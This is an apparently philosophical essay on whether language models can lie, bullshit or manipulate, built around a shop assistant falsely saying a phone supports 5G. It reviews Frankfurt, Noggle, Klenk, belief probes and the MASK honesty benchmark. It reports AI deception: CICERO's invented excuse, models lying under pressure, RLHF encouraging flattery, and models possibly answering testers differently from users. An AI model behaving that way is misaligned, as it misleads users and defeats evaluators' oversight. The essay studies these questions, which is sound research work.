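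Heffer and Harris disagree about whether people with no special role can be negligent. Heffer holds that ordinary readers who repeat false news from a generally reliable source may be irresponsible but aren't negligent, because they have no specific duty of care. Harris replies with the peanut oil example, in which the speaker is only a guest at a meal. Harris prefers Jennifer Saul's account, which also considers the likely consequences of a statement and how easily the speaker could have avoided harm.

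Heffer and Harris both focus on what the speaker owed other people rather than on the speaker's attitude. Heffer asks what someone in the speaker's role should have done about the evidence, while Harris asks what a reasonable person would have done to avoid harming others. A human salesperson could be negligent by either standard. If the buyer then tells a friend that the phone supports 5G, only Harris would be willing to call that negligent too.

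### The dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known application of Frankfurt's idea to language models is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. As Wyatt explains in *Output first* (2026), they define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth, and call it *hard* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims and *soft* otherwise. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit.

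Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers made it to produce convincing, humanlike text. They think it may also produce hard bullshit, if we can treat its function of imitating human speech as an intention to pass for an ordinary speaker.

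*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article in Scientific American, objects to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, something has gone wrong with eyesight that normally shows him the world. The article argues that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, so its false statements come from the same process as its true ones.

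Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, challenges the claim about design by arguing that predicting words can track the truth indirectly. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater had answered this point by saying that a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance. But David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, whose 2025 reply Wyatt summarises, note that developers fine-tune some models for correctness. When such a model gets something right, this isn't just a side effect of sounding human.

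Fisher also argues that if a model's words are like pebbles that happen to spell "hi", the model isn't saying anything, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Fisher therefore defines *mindless bullshitting* as responding to a request for facts with propositional content (something that can be true or false) without having assessed whether it is true.

A model can then stop bullshitting if its developers build in a way to check its answers. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It produced a detailed story about a garden party in 1992. When asked again a month later, it said there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but two replies can't establish this, since further training could have had the same effect. Fisher also describes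 systems that pass calculations to other software or retrieve statements from outside sources. Such systems can avoid bullshitting even if their answers are false and their sources are poor, as long as the process takes some account of truth.

A check counts as assessing the answer only if its result can change what the assistant tells the customer. Having a source isn't enough. In version A of the phone case, the assistant has a record that reads "no 5G" and still says "yes".

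Other critics think that only an agent can bullshit. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, a post on a Springer Nature site, objects that Frankfurt was describing people who have beliefs but choose to be indifferent to the truth. Routledge argues that a bullshitter needs an ulterior motive, because an actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. The example doesn't prove that a motive is necessary. Nobody expects an actor's lines to be true, which is enough to exclude them on Frankfurt's account, but the firm does expect the assistant's answer to be true.

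The indifference could also lie with the people who made the model. Liang and colleagues report that Carl Bergstrom defines bullshit by language models in terms of their designers' intent, because he thinks AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. *The Polite Liar* (2025) places the indifference in the reward function, the rule that scores a model's answers during training. If developers reward only customer satisfaction, a pleasing answer scores well whether or not it is true. The developers could have chosen a different reward, so it makes sense to ask whether they cared about truth. But their attitude doesn't determine what the assistant does, since developers who care a great deal about truth may still end up with an assistant that makes things up.

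Gunkel and Coghlan suggest that we ignore indifference and judge the output. They object that on Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account, everything a model produces is bullshit, including its good answers. Wyatt contrasts a list of five articles that ChatGPT made up with a report from Claude that found real flaws in a draft paper. It seems natural to call only the list bullshit. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

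This avoids any question about the model's mind, but it also loses a distinction we might want to keep between bullshit and an honest mistake. The firm wants to find out whether the phone supports 5G, and a false "yes" doesn't help it do that in any version. The answer is therefore bullshit in version C too, even if it comes from an honest salesperson who trusted a faulty record.

Wyatt treats the activity of bullshitting separately, as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. A model that always answers is disposed to produce bullshit on subjects where it has no relevant information, unlike a model that answers only when it has the information. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters only in a rather weak sense.

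### A stone, a compass and a shop assistant

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument for soft bullshit depends on treating a lack of concern for truth as indifference to it. They recognise that rocks have no concern for truth either, and that it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech, and that its designers made it to be convincing. The reply is reasonable, but by making it they concede that a lack of concern isn't enough for bullshit.

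Indifference may require the ability to care. We call a person indifferent to music if they could enjoy it but don't, and we wouldn't say this of a table. Gunkel and Coghlan make a similar point about truth. A human bullshitter can care about it, but it is highly contentious whether a language model can. If indifference requires this ability, a speaker without a mind can't be indifferent to truth and so can't bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

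Alternatively, we could follow Fisher and look at the speaker's place in a conversation. People ask shop assistants for facts but not stones, so this approach excludes the stone without requiring a mind. It might include a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions with a random phrase. That seems harmless while everyone treats it as a toy, but if a bank used one to answer questions about mortgages, its customers would have a serious complaint.

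Their complaint wouldn't be that the ball doesn't care about the truth. Routledge's example of a compass shows why. A compass doesn't care where north is, but it helps us find north because its needle responds to the Earth's magnetic field. The ball gives the same range of answers whatever the facts are. Since neither cares about the truth, this can't explain why only the compass is useful.

We can adapt Stokke and Fallis's test to the shop's assistant by replacing the speaker's beliefs with the product record. The question is then whether the assistant would have answered differently if the record had been different. An assistant that says "yes" in versions A, B and C fails. One that says "no" in version A, says it doesn't know in version B and says "yes" in version C passes, although its answer in version C is false and still costs the firm £600. The adapted test lets us identify something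 like an honest mistake by a speaker that may have no beliefs, which the definitions of lying and deceiving couldn't do.

The test also allows for degrees, since an assistant may follow its record most but not all of the time. Liang and colleagues' "Bullshit Index" applies a related idea to a model's estimated beliefs.

We can call an assistant that fails this test indifferent to the truth, but only in the sense that the sea is indifferent to sailors, which is not an accusation. Wittgenstein's complaint about Pascal was that she wasn't trying, which is a fair complaint only against someone who could have tried. The shop could have tested the assistant on phones without 5G before letting it answer customers. If a reasonable shop would have done so, Harris's charge of negligence applies to the shop, whether or not the assistant can care about anything.

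## Whether manipulation requires intent

A shop can steer its customers without telling them anything false. Suppose an online phone shop's order page shows a clock counting down to midnight. The price will be the same tomorrow, and the shop never claims otherwise, but a business owner feels rushed and orders ten phones without looking at other models. If a marketing manager added the clock to rush people, most of us would call it manipulation. The case is harder to classify if a program added the clock because it raised sales, and nobody at the shop ever thought about why it worked.

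### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough families. In one, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. A subliminal advert that made people buy a drink would be a clear example, if such adverts worked as well as people imagine. Ordinary tactics rarely bypass reasoning completely, so several writers instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But nagging and guilt trips can be manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Michael Klenk also objects, in *(Online) Manipulation*, that under this definition a salesperson's ploy stops being manipulation if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesperson's behaviour is the same.

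According to trickery theories, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous, although his wife is innocent. Pressure theories start from cases such as a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient can still refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Pressure theories can explain nagging, which trickery theories can't, but they don't explain what Iago does to Othello. Some philosophers therefore accept either trickery or pressure as enough for manipulation.

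Theories in the same family can differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition mentions only what the target can notice, so it leaves room for unintended manipulation. Anne Barnhill's version of trickery requires only that the influence makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against their own interests. Other definitions in the same families explicitly require intent. Massimo Renzo writes of intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe pressure applied in a "deliberate and calculated way". In Claudia Mills's account, manipulators know that the reasons they offer are bad.

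### Leading someone astray on purpose

*Manipulative Actions* (Robert Noggle, 1996) gives the most influential account that requires intent. Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what we think we have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

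In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than he knows it deserves. He hasn't told her anything false, and she already knew what he wanted to eat, but he has still tried to lead her astray.

There is no agreed measure of how much sympathy or anger a situation deserves, so Noggle uses the influencer's own opinion of what would be ideal for the other person. This makes manipulation like lying, which depends on what the liar believes, not on what is true. Noggle also argues that a rule against manipulation is useful only if people can tell when they are breaking it. People know whether they are trying to mislead someone, even when they can't know what is really appropriate for that person.

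This account has the advantage of not condemning particular techniques. A vivid description of starving children can be an honest appeal for sympathy or a way of exploiting it, depending on whether the speaker thinks the sympathy is appropriate. Conditioning can be therapy or brainwashing. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" might belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. We often can't tell from the words alone whether someone is manipulating.

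Surprisingly, the account also implies that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is justified. The same is true of a child who sulks for attention and believes she is entitled to it. Noggle accepts these results and adds that the sincere racist may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be racist. The philosopher Gillian Brock objected that an advertiser who believes in the product but sells it by non-rational persuasion still seems manipulative. Noggle replied that such an advertiser isn't a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't a liar.

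If Noggle is right, the countdown clock is manipulation only if someone wanted customers to feel more hurried than that person thought they should. A program without beliefs can't have a view on how hurried customers should feel, so it can't manipulate anyone in this sense.

### Baron on recklessness and Manne on Joan

Marcia Baron thinks manipulation doesn't require an intent to give someone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In a 2014 essay on the *mens rea* (guilty mind) of manipulation, she argues that a manipulator need only aim to get another person to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about how. For example, a salesperson who wants an order signed today might flatter the buyer, sigh, mention his sick child and hint that stocks are low, trying one thing after another until something works. He isn't trying to give the buyer a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, and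 he would be just as happy if a good argument worked. But it seems odd to say that he isn't manipulating the buyer.

Baron's earlier work helps to explain why she puts the fault here. She had described manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much, the opposite of steering them too little, as when a host fails to stop a drunk guest from driving home. A person can steer others too much without wanting them to make a mistake. Steering others too much would be too broad as a definition of manipulativeness, since it also covers people who make threats or who keep giving good arguments after being asked to stop.

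Baron also argues that a manipulator need not be aware of her own aim, and an example from Kate Manne makes this plausible. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. In Manne's telling, Joan seems to be trying to cause this guilt, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

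Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. Noggle's account gives another reason to deny it. If Joan believes her relatives have neglected her, she may also believe they ought to feel guilty, and then she isn't leading them astray by her own standards. She would be in the same position as the sulking child. Yet Joan's relatives would probably feel manipulated, and finding out that she sincerely resented them might not change their minds.

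Joan's case is weaker evidence about machines. Her wishes and resentments explain why she chooses such expensive presents. The example suggests that people can hide an aim from themselves, but it gives us no reason to think that something with no aims could manipulate. Baron's view has a similar limit. If recklessness means going ahead while aware of a risk, as it does in the *Model Penal Code*, then a manipulator must at least notice that her methods may be bad.

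### Klenk on influence that disregards reasons

Klenk's account is the one that people most often apply to technology. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he defines manipulation by two conditions:

1. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The manipulator disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

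A meditation app's reminders illustrate the difference. The designers are manipulating users if they chose the reminders only to keep people using the app, but not if they chose them to show people why they might want to meditate. Users may have excellent reasons to meditate in both cases, but whether they are being manipulated depends on why the designers chose this way of influencing them.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk defends the idea with two cases that challenge Noggle's view. A school cafeteria manager puts the salad where pupils will reach for it first. He wants them to eat well but doesn't care whether they understand why salad is good for them. A politician wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about the environment and would have used any other message that worked. Klenk thinks both are manipulators, even though neither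 wants to give anyone a faulty belief or desire.

The same paper turns the account into a pair of tests. An influence escapes the charge of manipulation only if it passes both:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method does reveal reasons to the target.

The politician fails the first test because she would have used a bad argument if it had won more votes. An assistant that says "yes" regardless of what its record contains also fails, even when "yes" happens to be correct.

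The second test may count people who have done nothing wrong as manipulators. In version C of the phone case, an honest salesperson reads the faulty record and tells the firm that the phone supports 5G. There is no reason to buy the phone, so the salesperson's answer can't reveal one, and the test, taken literally, makes the salesperson a manipulator. We can avoid this by treating the method as "answering from the record", which usually does reveal reasons, but then the result depends on how broadly we describe the method. The definition in *(Online) Manipulation* avoids the problem, since the honest salesperson doesn't disregard anything.

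Klenk has called this kind of influence careless, negligent and, more recently, indifferent. None of these words has its legal meaning here. A fraudster may plan every detail of a deception carefully and still count as careless, because he ignores whether his victims will see their reasons clearly.

It follows that much ordinary commerce is manipulation, because sellers want to sell and don't usually choose their methods to help buyers think. Parents also manipulate their small children constantly. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation isn't always bad. The reply is consistent, but it means that calling something manipulation doesn't imply wrongdoing. When the firm's owner complains that the clock manipulated him, he means to accuse the shop of something. On this account, his complaint would apply equally to a parent who gets a toddler into a coat by making it a game.

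### An algorithm that keeps what works

The countdown clock could easily have come from an automatic test, in which software shows one version of the page to some visitors and another to the rest, counts the orders, and keeps the version that sells more. It then tries another change. Harry Brignull, who writes about deceptive web design, describes tools that run these tests and install the winning design without anyone having to approve it. The website-testing algorithm described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works this way, though its target might also be time spent on a site or votes for a candidate.

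RLHF does something similar with language. If flattery or false confidence earns better ratings, the model may do more of it without anyone having asked for it. So whatever we decide about the clock will probably apply to some of what chatbots do. Anyone who defines manipulation for AI systems, as Tarsney and Micah Carroll have done, has to decide whether to include these cases.

We could drop the requirement of intent, or of any other state of mind, and call an influence manipulative if it works by bypassing people's reasoning or causing them to make mistakes. The clock would then be manipulative, whoever or whatever put it there, because it makes customers feel a hurry that they have no reason to feel.

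This view has trouble with accidents. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a person unintentionally causes a man called Daniel to feel an overwhelming desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Similarly, if the wind turns a road sign and drivers follow it to the wrong town, the sign has misled them, but it seems absurd to say that it manipulated them. The view therefore counts too many things as manipulation, unless we add a condition that excludes such accidents.

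**Intent is needed, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate.** This view deals easily with Daniel and the road sign. It also fits the way we treat accidents elsewhere. Passengers on a crowded underground train can't help bumping into each other, but someone who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door has done something quite different.

If manipulation requires intent, a shop could stop manipulating its customers by replacing its marketing manager with software that finds the same tricks. The customers would still see the same countdown clock and feel the same pressure, so they would have no reason to think the manipulation had stopped. Ayres and Balkin have a similar worry about legal liability. A defender of the intent requirement can say that the shop is still doing something wrong, but that we need another word for it. Explaining that wrong, however, would probably involve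 the same features of the clock that made it seem manipulative.

The Encyclopedia entry attributes to Jessica Pepp and co-authors the idea that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense than people do, and to Sven Nyholm the idea that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influence. Pepp and her co-authors describe their project more ambitiously in their Cardiff article, where they hope to refine the view that manipulation needs no intention so that it covers manipulative algorithms but excludes cases like Daniel's.

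It is cautious and probably true to call an influence "manipulation-like", but we need to know how it resembles manipulation. The obvious test is whether we would call the influence manipulation if a person had chosen it on purpose. The clock passes this test, but so does the road sign, because a prankster who turned it round would be tricking drivers. The looser term also leaves it unclear whether customers can complain about manipulation-like influence as they do about manipulation.

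**Lack of care is enough.** Klenk's account seems to fit this case, since the software keeps whatever sells, whether or not it helps customers see their reasons. But software can't disregard anything if disregard requires the ability to care, which is also the objection to calling a stone indifferent to the truth.

Klenk offers a way round this by replacing the manipulator's attitude with the method's function. On a video site, the function of the button that offers the next video is to keep people watching, not to reveal reasons for watching, so the button is manipulative whatever anyone thinks or feels. This version also explains the road sign well. The sign's function is to show drivers where to go, and the wind had no goal when it turned the sign, so the sign isn't manipulative even when it is wrong. The clock is on the page only because it makes people buy, so it is manipulative.

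Without the manipulator's attitude, though, the condition covers some harmless objects. An alarm clock's function is to wake people up, and it doesn't do this by showing them their reasons for getting up. The condition also covers good designs that are kept for the wrong reason. Suppose the shop's software keeps a clear list of features on the page because customers buy more when it's there. The list does help customers decide, but that isn't why the software kept it. Like the politician with the sound arguments, the list fails the first of Klenk's tests.

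Klenk recognises a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation* he asked whether machines could aim to reveal reasons, given that most of them couldn't understand causes, and he cited a 2018 book. Today's language models can explain the reasons for and against buying a 5G phone, so this argument is now much weaker. But an assistant that can explain reasons may still produce whichever answer gets the best ratings. Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that user. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation. The test doesn't require finding an attitude inside the system, but someone has to decide what the reason-revealing answer would have been.

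**The designer's lack of care is enough.** The carelessness may lie with the people who set up the test, who can care about customers but chose to measure only sales. On this view, the algorithm is manipulative if they didn't take enough care to keep it from using manipulative methods. That is a natural way to describe a shop that let software rewrite its pages and never looked at the results. Whether such people also deserve blame is a separate question.

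This answer uses the word it is supposed to explain. Designers have to know which methods are manipulative before they can take care to avoid them, so we still need an account of what is wrong with the clock. The answer also makes the verdict on two identical pages depend on their history. Suppose a second shop reviewed every design and tested for undue pressure, but missed the same clock. Its customers feel just as rushed, yet according to this answer its clock isn't manipulative because the staff were careful. The answer also comes close to implying that the council manipulated drivers if it carelessly forgot to tighten the bolts on the road sign. Nobody would say that, because the council wasn't trying to get drivers to go anywhere in particular.

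The table compares four of these answers. It leaves out the looser sense of "manipulate", which can't be applied to a case until someone specifies how similar to human manipulation an influence must be.

| What makes an influence manipulative | Clock, careless shop | Clock, careful shop | Clear list of features, kept because it sells | Road sign turned by the wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works through a mistake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
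| Someone intends to lead people astray | No | No | No | No |
| It aims at an effect, and its function isn't to reveal reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It works through a mistake, and the people responsible took too little care | Yes | No | No | Only if the council was careless |

The answer that seems most natural to me, and perhaps to most customers, is "yes" for both clocks and "no" for the list and the sign, but none of the rows gives that answer.

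An influence can be counted as manipulative if it works through a mistake and exists because it gets people to do something. A road sign turned by the wind doesn't meet the second condition, because the wind didn't turn it in order to send drivers anywhere. A list of features doesn't meet the first, because it doesn't cause a mistake. Meeting both conditions doesn't require intention, but it does require a process that selects influences for their effect on people.

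### Doing without a definition

Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation is a cluster concept, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary, so he would not expect any such formula to work for every case. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites the cluster. It fits better when the influencer intends to work on someone in this way, gets into the person's head, exploits a psychological weakness or hides what is going on. It also fits better when the effects are unwelcome or the influence is out of place in the situation. Intention is only one of these features, so an influence can lack it and still be fairly manipulative.

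The clock exploits a weakness, and it has a hidden purpose and an effect that customers may not want. The turned road sign also has unwelcome effects, but it doesn't exploit any weakness in drivers, who are right to trust road signs. On Cohen's view, the clock is therefore closer than the sign to the clear cases of manipulation, but the view doesn't tell a regulator or a tester where to draw the line.

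Some evidence suggests that ordinary people don't have a single condition in mind either. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, reports an unpublished experiment with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock in which participants read short descriptions of standard cases, such as Othello's. Participants agreed that these were manipulation but disagreed about whether the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. This fits Cohen's view, although people can agree on examples of something without knowing its definition.

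Klenk draws a different conclusion by separating acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He argues that people are manipulated when an injustice explains, in the right way, what they think or do. If Iago were a robot, Othello's jealousy would be just as much a product of manipulation. A machine could therefore manipulate people in this sense without any intentions. But if a bad dream had made Othello jealous, he would have been unlucky rather than manipulated. To apply this to the clock, we would have to say what injustice it does to customers, though Klenk allows that the injustice may be very small.

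Sophie Gibert also looks for an independent wrong, but she uses it to explain why manipulation is wrong rather than to define it. She argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, and that we can answer important moral questions about it without a definition. The firm's owner wouldn't have to prove that the software manipulated him. If he had a right not to be misled about whether the offer ended at midnight, he could complain that the shop had infringed it. A customer who knew that the price would stay the same, but still gave in to the ticking clock, would find it harder to name a right that the shop had infringed. Gibert must either find one or deny that the shop wronged that customer.

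## Whether language models have beliefs, and tests that compare beliefs with statements

On the traditional definitions, the shop's assistant can lie to or deceive the firm only if it believes that the phone lacks 5G. Researchers have built tests that assume language models can have beliefs. The tester estimates what a model believes, records what it tells people and counts the mismatches. A mismatch is evidence of lying only if what the tester has identified deserves to be called a belief.

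### The case for beliefs

The usual argument that machines can have beliefs starts from functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. An octopus can feel pain although its brain is very different from ours, so perhaps a belief doesn't need a human brain either. Park, Goldstein and colleagues apply this argument to AI in the appendix to their 2024 survey, *AI Deception*. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to believe a claim is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the claim were true. For example, someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry is disposed to take an umbrella.

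On this approach, we have good reason to think that a system has beliefs if we can't explain its behaviour well without them. Interpretationists go further and say that having beliefs consists in behaving in ways that beliefs explain well. Park and colleagues give the example of CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game. CICERO once went offline for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues explain this answer by CICERO's goal of winning, which required the other players' trust. However, CICERO had learned to write messages from those of human players, so it may have produced a typical human excuse without any such goal.

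Other functionalists look for beliefs in a system's internal states. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are internal states that can be true or false, cause behaviour, and mostly work as common sense says beliefs do. There is some evidence of such states in language models. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. They could nevertheless read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and altering that activity changed the moves it predicted. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), conclude that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for us to credit the models with beliefs and desires.

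### Parrots and characters

Sceptics think this evidence concerns only the form of language, not its meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It can keep up small talk, but it fails when a bear attacks one of them and he asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) contrasts this view with accounts on which training gives a model the right kind of connection to the world.

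The octopus comparison is less persuasive for the shop's assistant. A human salesperson has never seen a 5G signal either, and knows which phones support 5G only from the product record. The sceptic can reply that the salesperson has handled phones, which gives the words in the record their meaning. But many language models now take in images as well as text, and some use other software to carry out tasks, so it has become harder to say what contact with the world they lack.

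Others regard whatever a model says as role-play. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start. A model will say that it has chosen one, answer the questions and name an object at the end. But if it generates the last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, which suggests that it never chose one. If the shop's assistant works in the same way, it may confidently answer "yes" without having a settled view about the phone.

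Park and colleagues reply that models can learn to adopt deceptive roles, which are dangerous whether or not anyone believes anything. This danger is a good reason to monitor the roles, but it doesn't show that the model has lied. An actor who plays a salesman and takes real customers' money deceives them because the actor knows the truth about the goods. On the role-play view, though, it is doubtful that any actor with beliefs is behind the assistant's character.

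### Four conditions for a belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), try to make the dispute easier to test. They propose four conditions that an internal state of a model should meet if we are to treat it as a belief:

1. **Accuracy:** on subjects that we would expect the model to know about, the state usually matches the facts.
2. **Coherence:** the model doesn't represent a statement and its negation as both true, and its states for related statements fit together.
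3. **Uniformity:** the same kind of state represents truth on different subjects, such as phones and geography.
4. **Use:** the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

If a state were "true" no more often for true statements than for false ones, we would have no reason to think that it represented truth. This is why accuracy is a condition, even though people have many false beliefs.

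The condition of use is hard to apply in version A of the phone case, where the record reads "no 5G" and the assistant answers "yes". Suppose a state inside the assistant represents the phone as lacking 5G. If that state had no effect on the assistant's behavior, it wouldn't be a belief. If it affects some answers but not those given to customers, we can more plausibly say that the assistant has the belief and ignores it when answering customers. So a tester who wants to show that a model disregards its beliefs must find another setting in which the model uses them.

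### Estimating a belief

In their experiment with a virtual shop, Liang and colleagues estimated a model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers to a multiple-choice question. A model has such probabilities because it writes by assigning one to each word or word fragment that might come next. The question had only two possible answers, "1" for yes and "2" for no, and the researchers acknowledge that the probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

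The question doesn't let the model answer "I don't know". A probability of 0.5 could therefore reflect either conflicting evidence or the lack of any belief. A high probability is also hard to interpret when the record is blank. If the model has learned that most recent phones support 5G, it might reasonably give "yes" a probability of 0.9. Telling the customer "yes" would then be overconfident but consistent with the model's estimated belief. Liang and colleagues would still count the answer as deceptive.

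A tester can instead ask the same question several times. An answer that keeps changing was probably a guess. But a consistent answer isn't always a belief, since a model can repeat a common misconception, or a phrase its training rewarded, as reliably as a fact. The method also assumes that the model answers truthfully when nobody is pressing it to do otherwise. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, cite evidence that models can often tell a test from an ordinary conversation, so a model might give a tester a different answer than it would give a customer.

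In the third method, researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes statements they know to be true or false, then use the recordings to train a simple program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The probe may instead learn something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that probes that worked on simple statements could fail when "not" was added. Even a probe that passes this test might detect a state that the model doesn't use.

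Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on a pattern of internal activity by changing that pattern and seeing whether the answers change. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did something like this with two Llama-2 models. They measured how the models' activity differed between prompts for honesty and prompts for dishonesty, then trained the models towards the honest pattern. The models' honesty scores rose by 6.6% and 13.1%. Adding an instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%, so the training didn't clearly work better. The activity it changed may also have had more to do with a style of answering than with beliefs about any particular fact.

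### MASK

Ren and colleagues introduced the MASK benchmark to separate honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Many earlier tests measured only whether a model's answers were true, so a model could improve its score by learning more.

Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for instance while drafting a press statement. The tester then asks about the fact three times in neutral terms. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, the tester also asks two related questions to check whether the model's answers are consistent. Another language model works out what the tested model claimed and what it believes, and a program compares the two. The researchers labelled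 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic result in 86.4% of cases.

MASK counts a lie when a model's statement contradicts its belief, but not when the model evades the question or shows no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues recognise that philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs, and use "belief" to mean answers that stay consistent when nobody is pressing the model to lie.

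MASK therefore stays close to the traditional definition of lying. It would count the assistant's "yes" in version A as a lie if the assistant said "no" when asked neutrally. It would classify the assistant in version C as honest but inaccurate. In version B, an assistant that told the tester it didn't know would have no belief to contradict, so MASK would not count it as lying even if it told every customer "yes".

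The traditional definition also requires an intention to deceive, which MASK doesn't test for separately. The researchers tried to write situations in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and treated the intention as part of the situation. This works reasonably well when the model conceals a fact from the person it is talking to, but less well when it writes disinformation at a user's request. In that case the model may be helping the user lie to others, as a speechwriter might, but it hasn't tried to make the user believe anything.

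A follow-up experiment gives some support to the classification. The researchers asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier answers were true. Its replies matched MASK's label of honest or lying in 83.6% of cases. The model can evidently recognise many of its false statements when asked, although this doesn't establish that it had the truth in mind when it made them.

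In the original results from March 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be slightly less honest. The researchers attributed the differences in honesty to design and later training, and more recent scores fit this explanation. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, now lists honesty scores from about 42 to 96 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 when it reasons before answering, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 60.1. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

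Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models, and more often follows some instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Scores from different developers may not be comparable, since SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists a variant of MASK called MASK-Rectified.

The high scores need careful interpretation because the honesty score is the share of examples in which a model does *not* lie, which includes evasions and cases without a clear belief. Scale Labs says that these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A model that lies in 40 examples out of 100, is honest in 30, and evades or has no clear belief in the other 30 would score 60, although it lied in 57% of the cases that allowed a comparison. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested leaving evasions out of the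 score, and one of the researchers replied that a model that always evades should count as never lying. This is fair for evasions, but it is harder to defend raising a model's honesty score when it makes confident claims about things on which it has no belief.

The prompt writers also chose prompts that worked against particular models from 2024, so later models may do better partly because they lack the weaknesses these prompts exploit. Some of the improvement probably also comes from training, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest made it lie less often.

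### The Bullshit Index

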